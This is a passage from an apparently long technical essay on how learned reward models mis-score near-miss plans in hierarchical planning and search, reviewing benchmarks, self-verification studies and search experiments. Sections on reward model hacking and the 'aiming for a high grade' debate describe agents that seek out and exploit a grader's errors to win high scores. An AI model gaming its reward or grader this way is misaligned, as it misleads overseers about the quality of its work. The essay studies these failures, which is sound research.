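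Choosing stage by stage also strengthens the optimiser's curse. Suppose a planner picks the highest-scoring of ten options at each of ten stages, every option is equally good, and each score has an error with a standard deviation of 1. Each chosen option scores 1.54 too high on average, so the plan scores 15.4 too high. If the planner instead wrote ten complete plans, with errors of the same size at each stage, and kept the one with the highest total, that plan would score only 4.9 too high on average. The excess is larger when choosing stage by stage because this finds the highest total among all ten billion possible combinations of options, rather than among ten plans.

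In practice the options differ in value, so choosing at every stage also finds more of the good ones. Using fewer, longer stages reduces the overestimate, which fits the noise experiment by Zawalski and colleagues.

### Judging a plan before its details exist

A planner that works with mid-level goals often has to judge a plan before working out its individual steps. Classical planning, which uses hand-written rules about what each action does, has a name for the property that would make this safe.

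Russell estimates in the lecture slides *Life* that a person performs about 20 trillion muscle actions in a hundred years. Rather than plan each one, people choose high-level actions, such as going to the airport, and fill in the details later. Each high-level action has possible refinements, which are sequences of more detailed actions. For example, one refinement of going to the airport is walking to the station and then taking the train.

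The *downward refinement property* holds if every high-level plan that appears to succeed has at least one refinement into basic actions that does succeed. Russell calls this the "Holy Grail" because it lets a planner commit to an abstract plan without having to go back and choose another. He also cites Bacchus and Yang's 1991 warning that it is naive to expect the property to hold in general. In the parcel example, the property fails if the caretaker has lost the key to room 12. The abstract plan "get the key, unlock the door, deliver the parcel" still appears to succeed, but no choice of detailed steps will make it work.

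Marthi, Russell and Wolfe published a theorem in 2007 showing that the property always holds if all the statements about what the high-level actions do are true. It is hard to find true statements about an action that the robot could carry out in many ways. They therefore describe each high-level action by its *reachable set*, which contains all the states the robot could bring about by choosing among the action's refinements. "Take a key from the caretaker" can end with the robot holding the key to room 12, the key to room 13, or any other. This uncertainty is harmless in principle, because the robot decides which of these states comes about.

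Exact reachable sets are often too complicated to write down, so the method uses two approximations. An upper description includes every state the action might reach and possibly some it can't. A lower description includes only states the action can definitely reach. If the lower description of a whole plan includes the goal, some refinement is certain to succeed. If the upper description doesn't include the goal, the planner can discard the plan. If only the upper description includes the goal, the planner needs more detail before it can decide.

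In Russell's warehouse example, a gripper has to carry blocks without passing through other blocks. The lower description of moving the gripper guarantees that the gripper will arrive only if the destination and the whole top row are free. On a problem that needed 90 steps, planners without such descriptions hadn't finished after 10,000 seconds.

A learned reward model gives an abstract plan a single score, which is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound. It may also be unclear whether the score refers to the best, a typical or the worst way of carrying out the plan. If the training labels come from running a particular low-level planner on each abstract plan, the score estimates how often that planner succeeds and may be wrong for a different planner.

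The plan can fail at either the abstract or the detailed level, and the two failures need different fixes. The wrong-key plan is a bad refinement of a good abstract plan. The reward model may be right to score "get the key" highly, and the mistake happens when the lower level picks a key without checking the room number. If the key is lost, the abstract plan itself is bad, and better scoring of the detailed steps helps only if the planner can go back and choose a different abstract plan.

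### When a low average error is not enough

Warnings about learned rewards are common. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, for example, mentions that a learned reward might overlook side effects or encourage an agent to seek power. A short calculation shows how low the error on test data would have to be to rule out such problems.

Suppose every plan has a true reward and a learned reward, both between 0 and 1, and the average error on the test data is ε. If a particular plan makes up a share p of that data, the error on it can't be more than ε/p, since a larger error would push the average above ε by itself. Let p_min be the share of the rarest plan. A planner that chooses the plan with the highest learned reward then falls short of the best plan's true reward by at most

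2ε / p_min

The factor of 2 is there because the model may score the best plan too low and the chosen plan too high. With 100 equally common plans and an average error of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 0.2. Ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion plans. Even if they are all equally common, the same guarantee requires an average error of at most one in 100 billion.

Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove results of this kind for reinforcement learning. A sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees low regret, meaning a small shortfall from the best achievable behaviour. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model can reach that level and still lead to behaviour with high regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises an agent for moving away from a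 reference behaviour, as is common when training language models on human feedback.

These results describe what can happen in the worst case, not how often it happens. A real reward model doesn't spread its errors in the most damaging way possible, and what it learns from one plan usually carries over to similar ones. The bound applies to both near-misses and bizarre plans because it depends only on how rare a plan is in the data. Developers can test the model on plenty of near-misses, such as wrong-key plans, which makes a low average error much stronger evidence that the model handles those plans correctly, but they can't do this for plans that nobody has thought of.

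### Plans unlike anything in the training data

Since 2022, AI alignment researchers have debated what happens when a capable planner searches hard for whatever a reward model scores highest. One argument concerns what its proponents call reward model hacking. It optimistically assumes that people can judge every outcome perfectly, but that asking them at every step is impractical, so developers train a reward model to stand in for their judgments. It also assumes that the agent does aim for a high score from this model and that it can plan, meaning it can find a promising sequence of actions without having tried it.

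The reward model will be wrong about some situations that its training data didn't cover, and image classifiers suggest how wrong it could be. When researchers adjust an image to make a classifier as confident as possible that it shows a dog, the result typically isn't a picture of a dog. Strange inputs vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and some of them can easily score higher than any photo of a real dog.

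The natural defence is to keep training the reward model while the agent works, using people's judgments of anything new the agent does. But this corrects the reward model only after the agent has acted. A planner can find a flaw in the reward model by simulating plans in its world model, then carry out a plan that does irreversible damage the first time. If the parcel robot snaps a key, feedback comes too late for that delivery, though it may help with the next. The argument mainly concerns failures that leave no chance to try again.

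Proponents of this argument concede that more capable reward models might become robust enough. They also concede that if the situations with the highest scores are close to the ones people like best, it is less clear that anything terrible would happen, though this depends on how close they are and how one measures closeness. The wrong-key plan shows that similar wording isn't enough, so the second concession is reassuring only if closeness means similar results.

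Most of this argument concerns strange inputs rather than near-misses. A planner that samples 16 plans from a language model will mostly get ordinary plans with ordinary mistakes. The argument applies more as the search moves further from what the language model would normally write.

### The case against aiming for a high grade

A broader argument is that developers shouldn't build agents whose only aim is to get a high grade for their plans. In the argument's example, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the actor aims only for a high grade, it benefits from any plan the grader overrates, and a clever enough actor will look for such plans, so the two parts of the system work against each other.

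The optimiser's curse is central to this argument. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so an actor that searches all of them will find the grader's worst errors. Bayesian discounting doesn't solve the problem, because it relies on assumptions about how plans and errors vary, and a wide enough search will find cases where those assumptions are wrong. According to the argument, a perfect grader may exist in theory, but nobody will build one.

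In one example, a mother wants her two children to work hard at school. One child cares about working hard, while the other cares only about whether she would judge that he is working hard. They behave alike at first, but as the second child gets cleverer, he finds ways to raise her opinion of him without working, and he prefers them. The first child may also misjudge a plan now and then, but he has no reason to look for ways to fool himself. The proposed alternative is therefore an agent that wants the result itself and thinks about how it plans, so that it avoids lines of thought likely to deceive it.

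This argument doesn't rule out every planner that uses a score. Someone who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't searching for whatever would sound most fun. Best-of-16 selection from a language model's plans looks more like this case than like a search through all possible plans, at least if training hasn't taught the language model to write plans that the reward model scores highly.

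Critics object that the alternative faces the same difficulty at an earlier stage. The mother has to instil the right value, and she could get it slightly wrong. A child who values difficult work, for example, might sign up for harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Critics argue that any method that selects plans strongly will produce bad results if it selects for slightly the wrong thing. Defenders reply that ordinary values tolerate small errors. Someone who cares a little too much about grades or learning will probably still do well at school, whereas one badly overrated plan is enough to ruin a search for the highest-rated plan.

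Another objection is that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular actor can't exploit its remaining errors, and that it can get help. For instance, it could use the reasoning that produced a plan as well as the plan itself. In the parcel example, that reasoning might show that the planner confused two rooms. Critics also point out that organisations that fund charitable projects evaluate many proposals, some of them written to impress, and respond by improving their evaluations rather than giving up on them. The reply is that funders have to put up with these applicants, while someone designing an AI system from scratch can leave out components that act like them.

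The debate is also about how the planner generates its plans. Considering only two or three plans doesn't make a planner safe, because its safety then depends on where those plans came from. But sampling plausible plans and giving some weight to a score is different from searching for the highest-scoring plan possible. Similarly, sampling from a language model usually gives readable text, whereas searching for the single most probable long text may well produce one word repeated many times. One participant in the debate pointed out that the two approaches are mathematically related, since maximising a score minus a penalty for unusual choices leads to a form of sampling. The practical question is then how strong the penalty should be.

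The objection about the grader's remaining errors seems the most relevant to current planners, which get their candidates from a language model and search only a limited number of them. It doesn't settle what would happen with a much more capable actor, and neither side presented experiments. Near-misses can also arise without an actor that looks for flaws. A planner that is only trying to deliver parcels but sometimes confuses 12 with 13 will produce them, and they will get through because the reward model scores them highly.

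### Letting the hierarchy narrow the search

Mid-level goals have mostly looked like a problem so far, but they might also keep a search away from the worst plans. Steiner's essay *Hierarchical planning* describes imaginary planners called context agents. A context is a small model of part of the world, with its own states and actions. The agent plans within one context and takes the plan's first action. Unless that is a basic action in the real world, the agent opens another context with its own goal. For example, "go to the store" is a single action when planning the groceries, but once chosen, it becomes the goal of a more detailed context whose actions include putting on shoes.

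If the agent learns its contexts from people, each context contains mostly the options that people would consider. The goal of getting groceries leads to a trip to the store, not to robbing the neighbour. In a larger example from Steiner, the goal of doing good leads to a context for choosing a cause, then to one for curing malaria, and finally to curing it. This choice of contexts may remove the plans that score highly for bad reasons, but it would also remove most other plans, including some excellent ones. Steiner is willing to regard that as a fair expression of what people value.

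A commenter asked whether this means telling the agent not to think creatively. Steiner replied that the agent could still choose "design a new solution" as an action, and that he sees limiting each reward function to its own context as an advantage. The essay acknowledges that context agents as described are impractical, and it reports no experiments.

The idea may help prevent strange plans, such as lowering the parcel from the roof. It would do much less to prevent near-misses such as taking the key to room 13, because that key hangs on the same board as the right one, and a person would also take a key from the board. The hierarchy could even make this mistake more likely. If the higher context passes down the goal "get the key" without the room number, the lower context can take the wrong key and still get a perfect score.

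## Tests that ask reward models to tell good plans from near-misses

Tests that measure only how reward models score plans differ most in how they determine which plans are good. Some use a panel of language models, and others use a program that follows the plan and checks whether it works.

### A benchmark of agent trajectories

Wang and colleagues built Plan-RewardBench from 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair answer the same request with the same tools, and the evaluator has to pick the better one. The trajectories include what the tools returned, so the evaluator judges each plan after an agent has carried it out. In the parcel example, the log would show that the door stayed shut, which ought to be easier to notice than the wrong key in a list of ten steps.

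The pairs fall into four families:

- *Complex planning* (484 pairs). The agent has to break a request into parts, call the right tools and combine the results.
- *Error recovery* (361 pairs). A tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to work out why and try something different.
- *Tool irrelevance* (275 pairs). None of the available tools can help, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't.
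- *Safety refusal* (51 pairs). The user asks for something harmful, sometimes after a long run of harmless requests.

Ordinary runs produced 70% of the trajectories. Wang and colleagues gave each task to several language models, with varying prompts and settings, and collected both good and bad attempts. Another 8% came from rule-based edits, which for planning tasks include arithmetic mistakes, swapped entities and dropped constraints. The remaining 22% came from the small text edits to top-scoring trajectories, each meant to introduce a single fault.

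Three language-model judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a written rubric, and the median became its score. Cases where the judges clearly disagreed went to a second review, and Wang and colleagues discarded those that stayed ambiguous. Finally, a judge compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and Wang and colleagues kept the pair only if the judge preferred the one with the higher score.

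Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was highest for safety, at 0.86, and lowest for planning, at 0.71. If two people guessing would agree half the time, a kappa of 0.71 means they disagreed on about one planning pair in seven. An evaluator that matches 85% of the planning labels may therefore be about as good as a person.

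One of the published planning pairs shows why people might disagree about which plan is better. A user asks an agent to add 5, 10 and 15, solve (x + 2)² − 3x = 30, where 30 is that total, and check the solutions. The user then asks what would happen if the total were 50 instead. In the preferred trajectory, the agent solves the equation with 50 straight away, while in the rejected one it first adds 5, 10 and 15 again. Both reach the same solutions, about 6.30 and −7.30, but the rejected one lost a point for the wasted call.

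Among the rejected planning trajectories, the main fault was redundant calls in 54% and wordiness in 18%. Another 19% completed only part of the task, 6% used the wrong tool or the wrong inputs, and 4% made up facts. Only these last three groups, 29% in all, clearly miss something that the goal requires. The planning results therefore measure a preference for efficient plans at least as much as an ability to notice errors that keep a plan from reaching its goal.

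### How the evaluators did

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators of three types. Six were ordinary reward models that score each trajectory separately. Three were reward models trained to choose between two trajectories and explain the choice, and the other twelve were general language models prompted to do the same. The fifteen that compare trajectories saw each pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first or second position. The table gives pairwise accuracy for four of the 21 evaluators. Guessing would score 50%.

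| Task | Pairs | Qwen-Plus (general model) | GPT-5 (general model) | RRM-32B (explains its choice) | INF-ORM 70B (separate scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one request, easy | 144 | 85% | 84% | 75% | 80% |
| Planning, one request, hard | 158 | 75% | 62% | 71% | 74% |
| Planning, several requests, easy | 109 | 68% | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 73 | 69% | 46% | 62% | 65% |
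| Error recovery | 361 | 74% | 69% | 67% | 70% |
| Tool irrelevance | 275 | 64% | 70% | 61% | 67% |
| Safety refusal | 51 | 56% | 85% | 60% | 59% |
| Average of the seven rows | | 70% | 69% | 66% | 69% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average of the 21 evaluators, but INF-ORM was less than a point behind, so the type of evaluator seems to matter less than the task. GPT-5 was the best at judging refusals but among the worst on the hardest planning pairs. There are only 73 of those pairs, so the standard error is about 6 points and GPT-5's 46% is consistent with guessing. Some comparisons may be slightly unfair because four of the tested models had also written trajectories or edits, though Wang and colleagues kept the models that made the labels separate from those that wrote the trajectories. Qwen-Plus wrote 17.5% of the trajectories, and it's unclear whether that helped or hurt its score.

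The effect of length is also uncertain. Accuracy held fairly steady for inputs below 4,000 tokens (fragments of words) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. But the longest single trajectory, including the list of tools, had 29,622 tokens, and no task averaged more than about 6,600, so the top range must count both trajectories together and probably contains few pairs. As the number of turns increased, however, accuracy rose before it fell. The language-model judges were right 60% of the time on trajectories of up to 5 turns, 72% at 16 to 20 turns, and 66% beyond 30. The reward models that score each trajectory separately went from 57% to 65% and then down to 52%.

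Some recurring mistakes fit the theory that reward models add up credit for plausible steps. Judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that simply answered, and they gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often preferred the trajectory that carried out the original request well. This mistake is closer to the parcel example, where a similar near-miss would be delivering the parcel to room 12 after hearing that it should go to room 14.

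### Language models against a plan validator

When a program can decide whether a plan works, the judgment doesn't depend on taste. In the puzzle Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time to build given stacks. Every action has preconditions. For example, the hand can't pick up a block that has another on top. A validator called VAL follows the plan from the starting position and rejects it if a precondition fails or if the goal doesn't hold at the end. Given a formal description of the office, VAL would reject the wrong-key plan at step 6, because the key doesn't fit.

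In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) used GPT-4 both to write Blocksworld plans and to check them. If GPT-4 rejected a plan, it wrote another, for up to 15 rounds. Across 100 problems, 45 of the final plans were invalid, and GPT-4 had accepted 38 of those, a false-positive rate of 84%.

Much of that figure comes from the loop stopping as soon as the checker accepts a plan. Suppose a checker accepts only one invalid plan in five, but the planner writes 15 invalid plans in a row. The chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%. A fairly good checker can therefore end up with a very high false-positive rate on the final plans. The rate for the whole loop doesn't measure how often GPT-4 would accept an invalid plan picked at random.

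That requires a fixed set of plans, which the same research group used in a follow-up. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans, 345 of them invalid. They report that it accepted 64 of the invalid plans (19%) and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones (15%). But the published counts are inconsistent. The breakdown by kind of plan adds up to 49 false acceptances, while the overall accuracy of 71.8% would imply 117. The false acceptance rate could therefore be between 14% and 34%.

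The breakdown is still informative, because the invalid plans differed in how close they were to working:

| Kind of invalid plan | Accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Random actions | 0 of 100 |
| Every action possible, but the goal not reached | 2 of 100 |
| An action whose preconditions don't hold | 30 of 100 |
| GPT-4's own invalid plans | 17 of 45 |

The wrong-key plan belongs in the third row because the robot can't turn the key at step 6. GPT-4 never accepted a random plan, but it accepted almost a third of the 100 plans with an impossible action. It often rejected the others for the wrong reasons, and it correctly identified both the failed action and its unmet preconditions in only 8 of the 100.

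Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before answering cut the false positives on Blocksworld to 26 of 345 (8%), but GPT-4 then rejected 24% of the valid plans. The improvement was larger in the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which players combine four numbers to make 24, where false positives fell from 10.4% to 0.2%. The effect of reasoning matters for search because an ordinary reward model scores plans without writing out any reasoning.

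### Planted errors and a planner's own errors

The Game of 24 also allows a rare comparison between near-misses planted by researchers and those produced by a model. Stechly and colleagues changed one number or one operation in correct expressions. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 accepted 17% of the expressions with a wrong number and 8% of those with a wrong operation, compared with 4.5% of random expressions. Based on the published totals, it also accepted 25 of the 71 wrong expressions it had written itself (35%).

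Part of that gap may come from the choice of puzzles, because GPT-4's own answers covered only the 100 that people take longest to solve. In Blocksworld, 38% of GPT-4's own invalid plans were accepted, compared with 30% of the plans with a planted impossible action, a difference in the same direction but too small to be conclusive. A plausible explanation is that a model that confuses rooms 12 and 13 when writing a plan will also confuse them when checking it. If so, tests with planted errors make a reward model look safer than it is whenever it is prone to the same mistakes as its planner, as it may be if both started from the same language model.

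### Newer models on the same puzzles

GPT-4's results are out of date. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked two later models to sort plans from PlanBench, a public set of formal planning problems, into valid and invalid. GPT-4o classified 80.4% of the plans correctly, and most of its errors came from rejecting about a third of the valid ones. GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to low, classified 99.6% correctly. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-4o accepted about 3% of the invalid plans and GPT-5 about 0.5%.

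GPT-5's result weakens any claim that language models can't recognise an invalid plan. But Ramani and colleagues don't separate the invalid plans by how close they come to working, so we can't tell how well GPT-5 does on near-misses. GPT-5 may also have seen some of these problems in training, since PlanBench dates from 2023.

They also tried having the language model translate each plan into a formal description, which a separate program then checked. GPT-5 did slightly worse this way. It produced nothing usable for 7% of the plans, and its accuracy on the rest was 95.9%. Even an exact check can pass a bad plan if the description is wrong. For example, if the description says that the key to room 13 opens room 12, the wrong-key plan passes.

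The same model, GPT-5, scored 46% on the hardest planning pairs in Plan-RewardBench. A PlanBench plan is either valid or invalid, while many Plan-RewardBench pairs depend on whether an agent wasted a call. PlanBench problems also state every rule, whereas an agent's log may be thousands of words long, with the decisive detail somewhere in the middle. GPT-5 would probably catch the wrong key if the prompt listed which key opens which door. It is unclear how well a smaller reward model would do without such a list and with a thousand plans to score.

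### Finding the wrong step in mathematics

Tests in mathematics require a model to locate errors as well as judge the whole solution. ProcessBench, the error-finding test that Zhang and colleagues used to compare training labels, uses an F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A model that accepts 95% of the correct solutions but locates the error in only 10% of the faulty ones gets 18, although the simple average is 52.5. Overlooking errors therefore lowers a model's score far more than it would on an ordinary accuracy test.

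On the hardest problems, even the reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels missed most errors. Locating an error is harder than rejecting a solution. GPT-4, for example, rejected many Blocksworld plans without finding what was wrong with them.

A wrong step in a proof is only partly like a failed mid-level goal in a plan. Readers can usually judge a proof step from the text above it, using rules that hold everywhere, but whether a goal such as unlocking a door succeeds depends on facts about the building that the plan may never mention.

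A plan can also fail at a later step than the one containing the mistake. In the wrong-key plan, the mistake is at step 3, but taking the key to room 13 is a valid action, so VAL would report the failure at step 6. A process reward model that scored step 3 high and step 6 low would match VAL's result but still be useless to a beam search, which might have discarded every plan with the right key before reaching step 6. In mathematics, by contrast, a solution normally stops being valid at the step where the mistake is made.

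Finally, a plan can reach a mid-level goal in several ways, so it can still succeed after a wrong step. For example, bringing the wrong key does no harm if the caretaker happens to unlock the door. A proof with a false step, by contrast, is faulty even if its final line is true.

### Which measure matters for a search

Ranking the same reward models by pairwise accuracy, false-positive rate or agreement with an exact check can give different orders, because each metric misses something that another measures.

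Pairwise accuracy does not depend on the overall level of the scores. Suppose a reward model gives the right-key plan 7.2 and the wrong-key plan 7.0 in one building, and 3.1 and 2.9 in another. It ranks both pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But any threshold low enough to accept both good plans also accepts the bad plan that scored 7.0. This causes errors if a planner accepts every plan above a fixed score, but not if it picks the highest-scoring plan for each building.

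The false-positive rate doesn't measure how often a model rejects valid plans. Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a version of Blocksworld with the actions renamed to words such as "feast" and "succumb". GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 397 invalid plans, a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but it also accepted only 3 of 103 valid ones. It agreed with the validator on 79.6% of plans, barely more than the 79.4% it would have reached by rejecting every plan.

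The false-positive rate also depends on which invalid plans are in the test. If we added 300 random plans to the ordinary Blocksworld set and GPT-4 rejected them all, its reported false-positive rate would drop from 19% to 10%, even though its handling of near-misses hadn't changed. Agreement with an exact check also depends on the mix of plans, but the correct answers don't come from a learned judge. In Plan-RewardBench, an evaluator is marked correct when it makes the same mistake as the panel that produced the labels.

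For best-of-N selection, the most relevant of these measures is pairwise accuracy on valid plans and near-misses for the same task, with both written by the planner and labelled by an exact check. None of the tests above has all of those features. Even that measure understates the difficulty, because a valid plan has to outscore all the competing plans at once, as in the earlier bell-curve example. For a planner with a fixed score threshold, the useful measures are the share of valid plans that pass and the share of near-misses that pass.

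Wang and colleagues ran one direct test of whether accuracy on their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, predicts results in use. An agent made four attempts at each task in a separate test of tool use, and different evaluators each chose one attempt. Always taking the first attempt scored 48.7, and always taking the best would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain, while a judge with near-chance accuracy on Plan-RewardBench scored 49.4. The five evaluators ranked in almost the same order as on the benchmark. This result is encouraging for pairwise accuracy, but with four attempts a good plan is compared with at most three others, and the chance that one of them is badly overrated is small.

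## Experiments that search or train against the score

Choosing among four attempts is likely to expose few of a reward model's errors. Comparing hundreds of partial plans in a search, or training a language model to write whatever scores well, is likely to expose more. Search uses the score only to decide which plans to keep, while training also changes the planner, which may start writing things it would almost never have written before.

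A measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, a problem called over-optimisation or Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) studied this problem in reward models. According to the summary in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), they found that as a model optimises a learned reward, its performance on the true objective eventually gets worse, and that a larger reward model delays the decline without preventing it. Coste and colleagues later found that the decline coincides with outputs drifting away from the reward model's training data. This drift explains strange outputs better than almost-correct ones.

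### A search that fell behind plain sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with the simplest alternative, generating many complete solutions without using a score. Two small language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, generated the solutions. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

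Two kinds of scorer guided the search: a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. Both started as copies of the language model that wrote the solutions, so they may have made some of the same errors.

At each step, the search wrote eight continuations of every partial solution it held, scored them all and kept the best. A search holding 32 partial solutions therefore compared 256 candidates per step and ended with 32 complete solutions. Yu and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct, and compared it with the coverage of the same number of solutions from plain sampling. Coverage assumes that an exact check finds the correct solution at the end, so it suits a planner that can run its finished plans in a simulator.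 The comparison favors the search, which writes about eight times as many steps to produce the same number of solutions.

With one finished solution each, the search guided by the process reward model led plain sampling by more than 20 points on GSM8K. At 16 solutions the search had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH with the value model, plain sampling caught up at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

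The table shows the search's lead over plain sampling, in points of coverage, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems at different difficulty levels. In the last row, the training data contained no Level 5 problems.

| Problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
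| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, new to the models | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

With 32 solutions, search fell much further behind plain sampling on Levels 3 and 5 than on Level 1, even though search is supposed to help most on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare. Search solved more problems as it kept more partial solutions, but it improved more slowly than plain sampling did.

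In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues increased only the selection pressure. They kept eight partial solutions but chose them from more candidates, up to 128. Coverage didn't improve, and in some settings it fell. A larger pool contains more good candidates but also more that the scorer overrates, as the optimiser's curse would predict.

### How the search lost the valid solutions

A search can fail because the language model never writes a good continuation or because the scorer rejects the good ones. To tell these apart, Yu and colleagues ran several continuations from each partial solution (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) and counted the partial solution as valid if any continuation reached the right answer. They applied this test to problems left unsolved by searches that used a value model to choose which 8 of 64 candidates to keep at each step. In 77% to 89% of these failures, depending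 on the language model and the problems, the search had valid candidates but discarded all of them.

This definition of "valid" has the same two weaknesses as the hard labels used to train some process reward models. It counts a flawed partial solution as valid if a continuation happens to repair its mistakes, so some of the discards may have been reasonable. It also misses some good partial solutions on hard problems. These errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and it's hard to say which is larger.

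Results from the first step support the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues generated up to 256 candidates for that step and compared the scorer's choices with those of a perfect selector. As the number of candidates grew, more of the problems had at least one valid candidate, but the scorer's choices improved only slightly, levelled off or got worse. Keeping 16 candidates instead of 2 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the full searches, the failures were most common at steps where few candidates were valid, which fits the earlier calculation about valid plans among many near-misses.

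Suppose a planner for the parcel task has 64 partial plans after step 3 and keeps 8. Thirteen have the right key, which opens room 12, and the rest have the key to room 13. Choosing 8 at random would keep at least one right-key plan 86% of the time. A reward model whose scores depend on the plan's opening but not on room numbers could easily do worse, because the eight plans it scores highest may all be versions of the same wrong-key plan.

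Something like this seems to have happened in the experiment. Yu and colleagues replaced the strict ranking with a lottery in which higher scores gave better odds. In its most random setting, the scores hardly mattered, since a candidate scored 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn first than a candidate scored 0. This lottery still kept a valid candidate more often than the ranking did, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 points on the new Level 5 problems. On GSM8K, where the scorer was more reliable, the gain was 1.6 points. These figures are for single selection steps, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many more problems a complete search would have solved.

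They also tried a form of lookahead, completing each partial solution once and giving it the score that the same value model assigned to the completed version. This improved results by 1.7 points on MATH, and by 6.0 points on Level 4 problems when the training data contained no Level 4 problems. The value model apparently scored complete solutions somewhat more accurately than partial ones.

Small losses at each step of a search also multiply, as they do over ten mid-level goals in a row. Plain sampling avoids this problem because it never discards anything.

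Misranking may not explain the whole gap. The 32 solutions from a beam search often share their first few steps, so they are less varied than 32 separate attempts, which by itself makes them less likely to include a correct one. Yu and colleagues also didn't examine whether the wrongly kept solutions were near-misses or had more obvious errors. Larger scorers or more training data might also reduce the problem, but the study tested neither.

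### A Sokoban position that looks nearly solved

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a nearly correct move can ruin a plan for good. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse but cannot pull them, so a push can be irreversible.

The squares along the top wall are numbered from the left, starting with the corner as square 1. The marked square is square 2, and the box is on square 5 with the player to its right. The other three boxes are already in place, so three pushes to the left solve the puzzle. A plan with two pushes leaves the box on square 3, where one more push would solve it. A plan with four pushes leaves the box in the corner, where it can never move again, because the player would have to stand inside the left wall to push it right or inside the top wall to push it down. The puzzle is then unsolvable.

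After two pushes, and again after four, three boxes are in place and the last is one square from its target. A score based on how many boxes are in place and how far the others are from their targets is the same for both positions, although one is a single push from success and the other can no longer be solved.

Zawalski and colleagues measured how often different planners ran into dead ends on boards with four boxes. The first three planners in the table consider one move at a time, and the others plan with subgoals.

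| Planner | Dead ends met during search |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search | 22.0% |
| Best-first search | 18.5% |
| A* search | 13.7% |
| Subgoals 4 moves ahead | 12.7% |
| Subgoals 8 moves ahead | 10.0% |
| Subgoals at varying distances | 8.9% |

All six used the same kind of learned value function, which estimates the distance to the solution and was trained on about 500,000 solved games. A solved game never passes through a dead end, so training included no examples of stuck boxes and nothing that would teach the value function to score them badly. This is an extreme case of the shortage of near-miss comparisons described earlier. The policy, which proposes moves, is partly protected because it imitates the solved games, which contain no fatal pushes.

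Recognising a dead end can be extremely hard. A handwritten rule can easily catch a box stuck in a corner, but boxes can also block one another in ways that take a long search to discover. Labelling enough of these positions to train a value function could therefore require a lot of computation.

A dead end wastes more of the search the longer the planner stays in it. In 128 searches from the same starting boards, best-first search got into dead ends 18 times and visited 4,431 positions there, or about 246 each time. A subgoal planner got into them 3 times and visited about 39 positions each time. Three cases are too few for a precise comparison, but the published examples show a plausible reason for the difference. In one, the value function gave high scores to two dead-end positions, so the subgoal planner explored them straight away. The next subgoals it generated required the stuck box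 to come free. The low-level policy couldn't find moves to free it, so no new subgoals entered the tree and the search went elsewhere. Best-first search only makes legal moves and has no subgoals that can fail in this way, so it went on pushing the other boxes around.

The system recovered because it tried to carry out the subgoal under the rules of the game, which works as an exact check. A language model that plans in words could write "free the box from the corner" as the next step and continue without such a check.

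### Planning in longer steps when the values are wrong

In the earlier noise experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, random errors in the values barely affected one subgoal method because, in the configuration they tested, that method hardly used the values. It moved from one proposed subgoal to the next for as long as it could, and used the value function only to choose where to restart when it got stuck. With completely random values, it restarted from a random position. A simpler subgoal method, which used the values more, still solved between 40% and 90% of the problems with random values, depending on the puzzle.

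A planner like this relies on the subgoal generator instead of the score. If the generator produces "take the key to room 13", the planner has no good score to fall back on.

Longer steps also help a planner that does rely on its values. Zawalski and colleagues analyzed a simplified search that picks the option with the best estimated value out of three. Each option moves up to k steps towards the goal or away from it, and each value estimate is off by a random amount of up to 20 steps. With single moves (k = 1), the search advances 0.025 steps per move on average. With 8-step subgoals, it advances 1.4 steps per subgoal, or 0.175 per move, seven times as fast. Good and bad subgoals differ more than good and bad single moves do, so errors of the same size hide the difference less often. With perfect values, the advantage mostly disappears. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent,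 so it doesn't cover a reward model that overlooks every wrong key.

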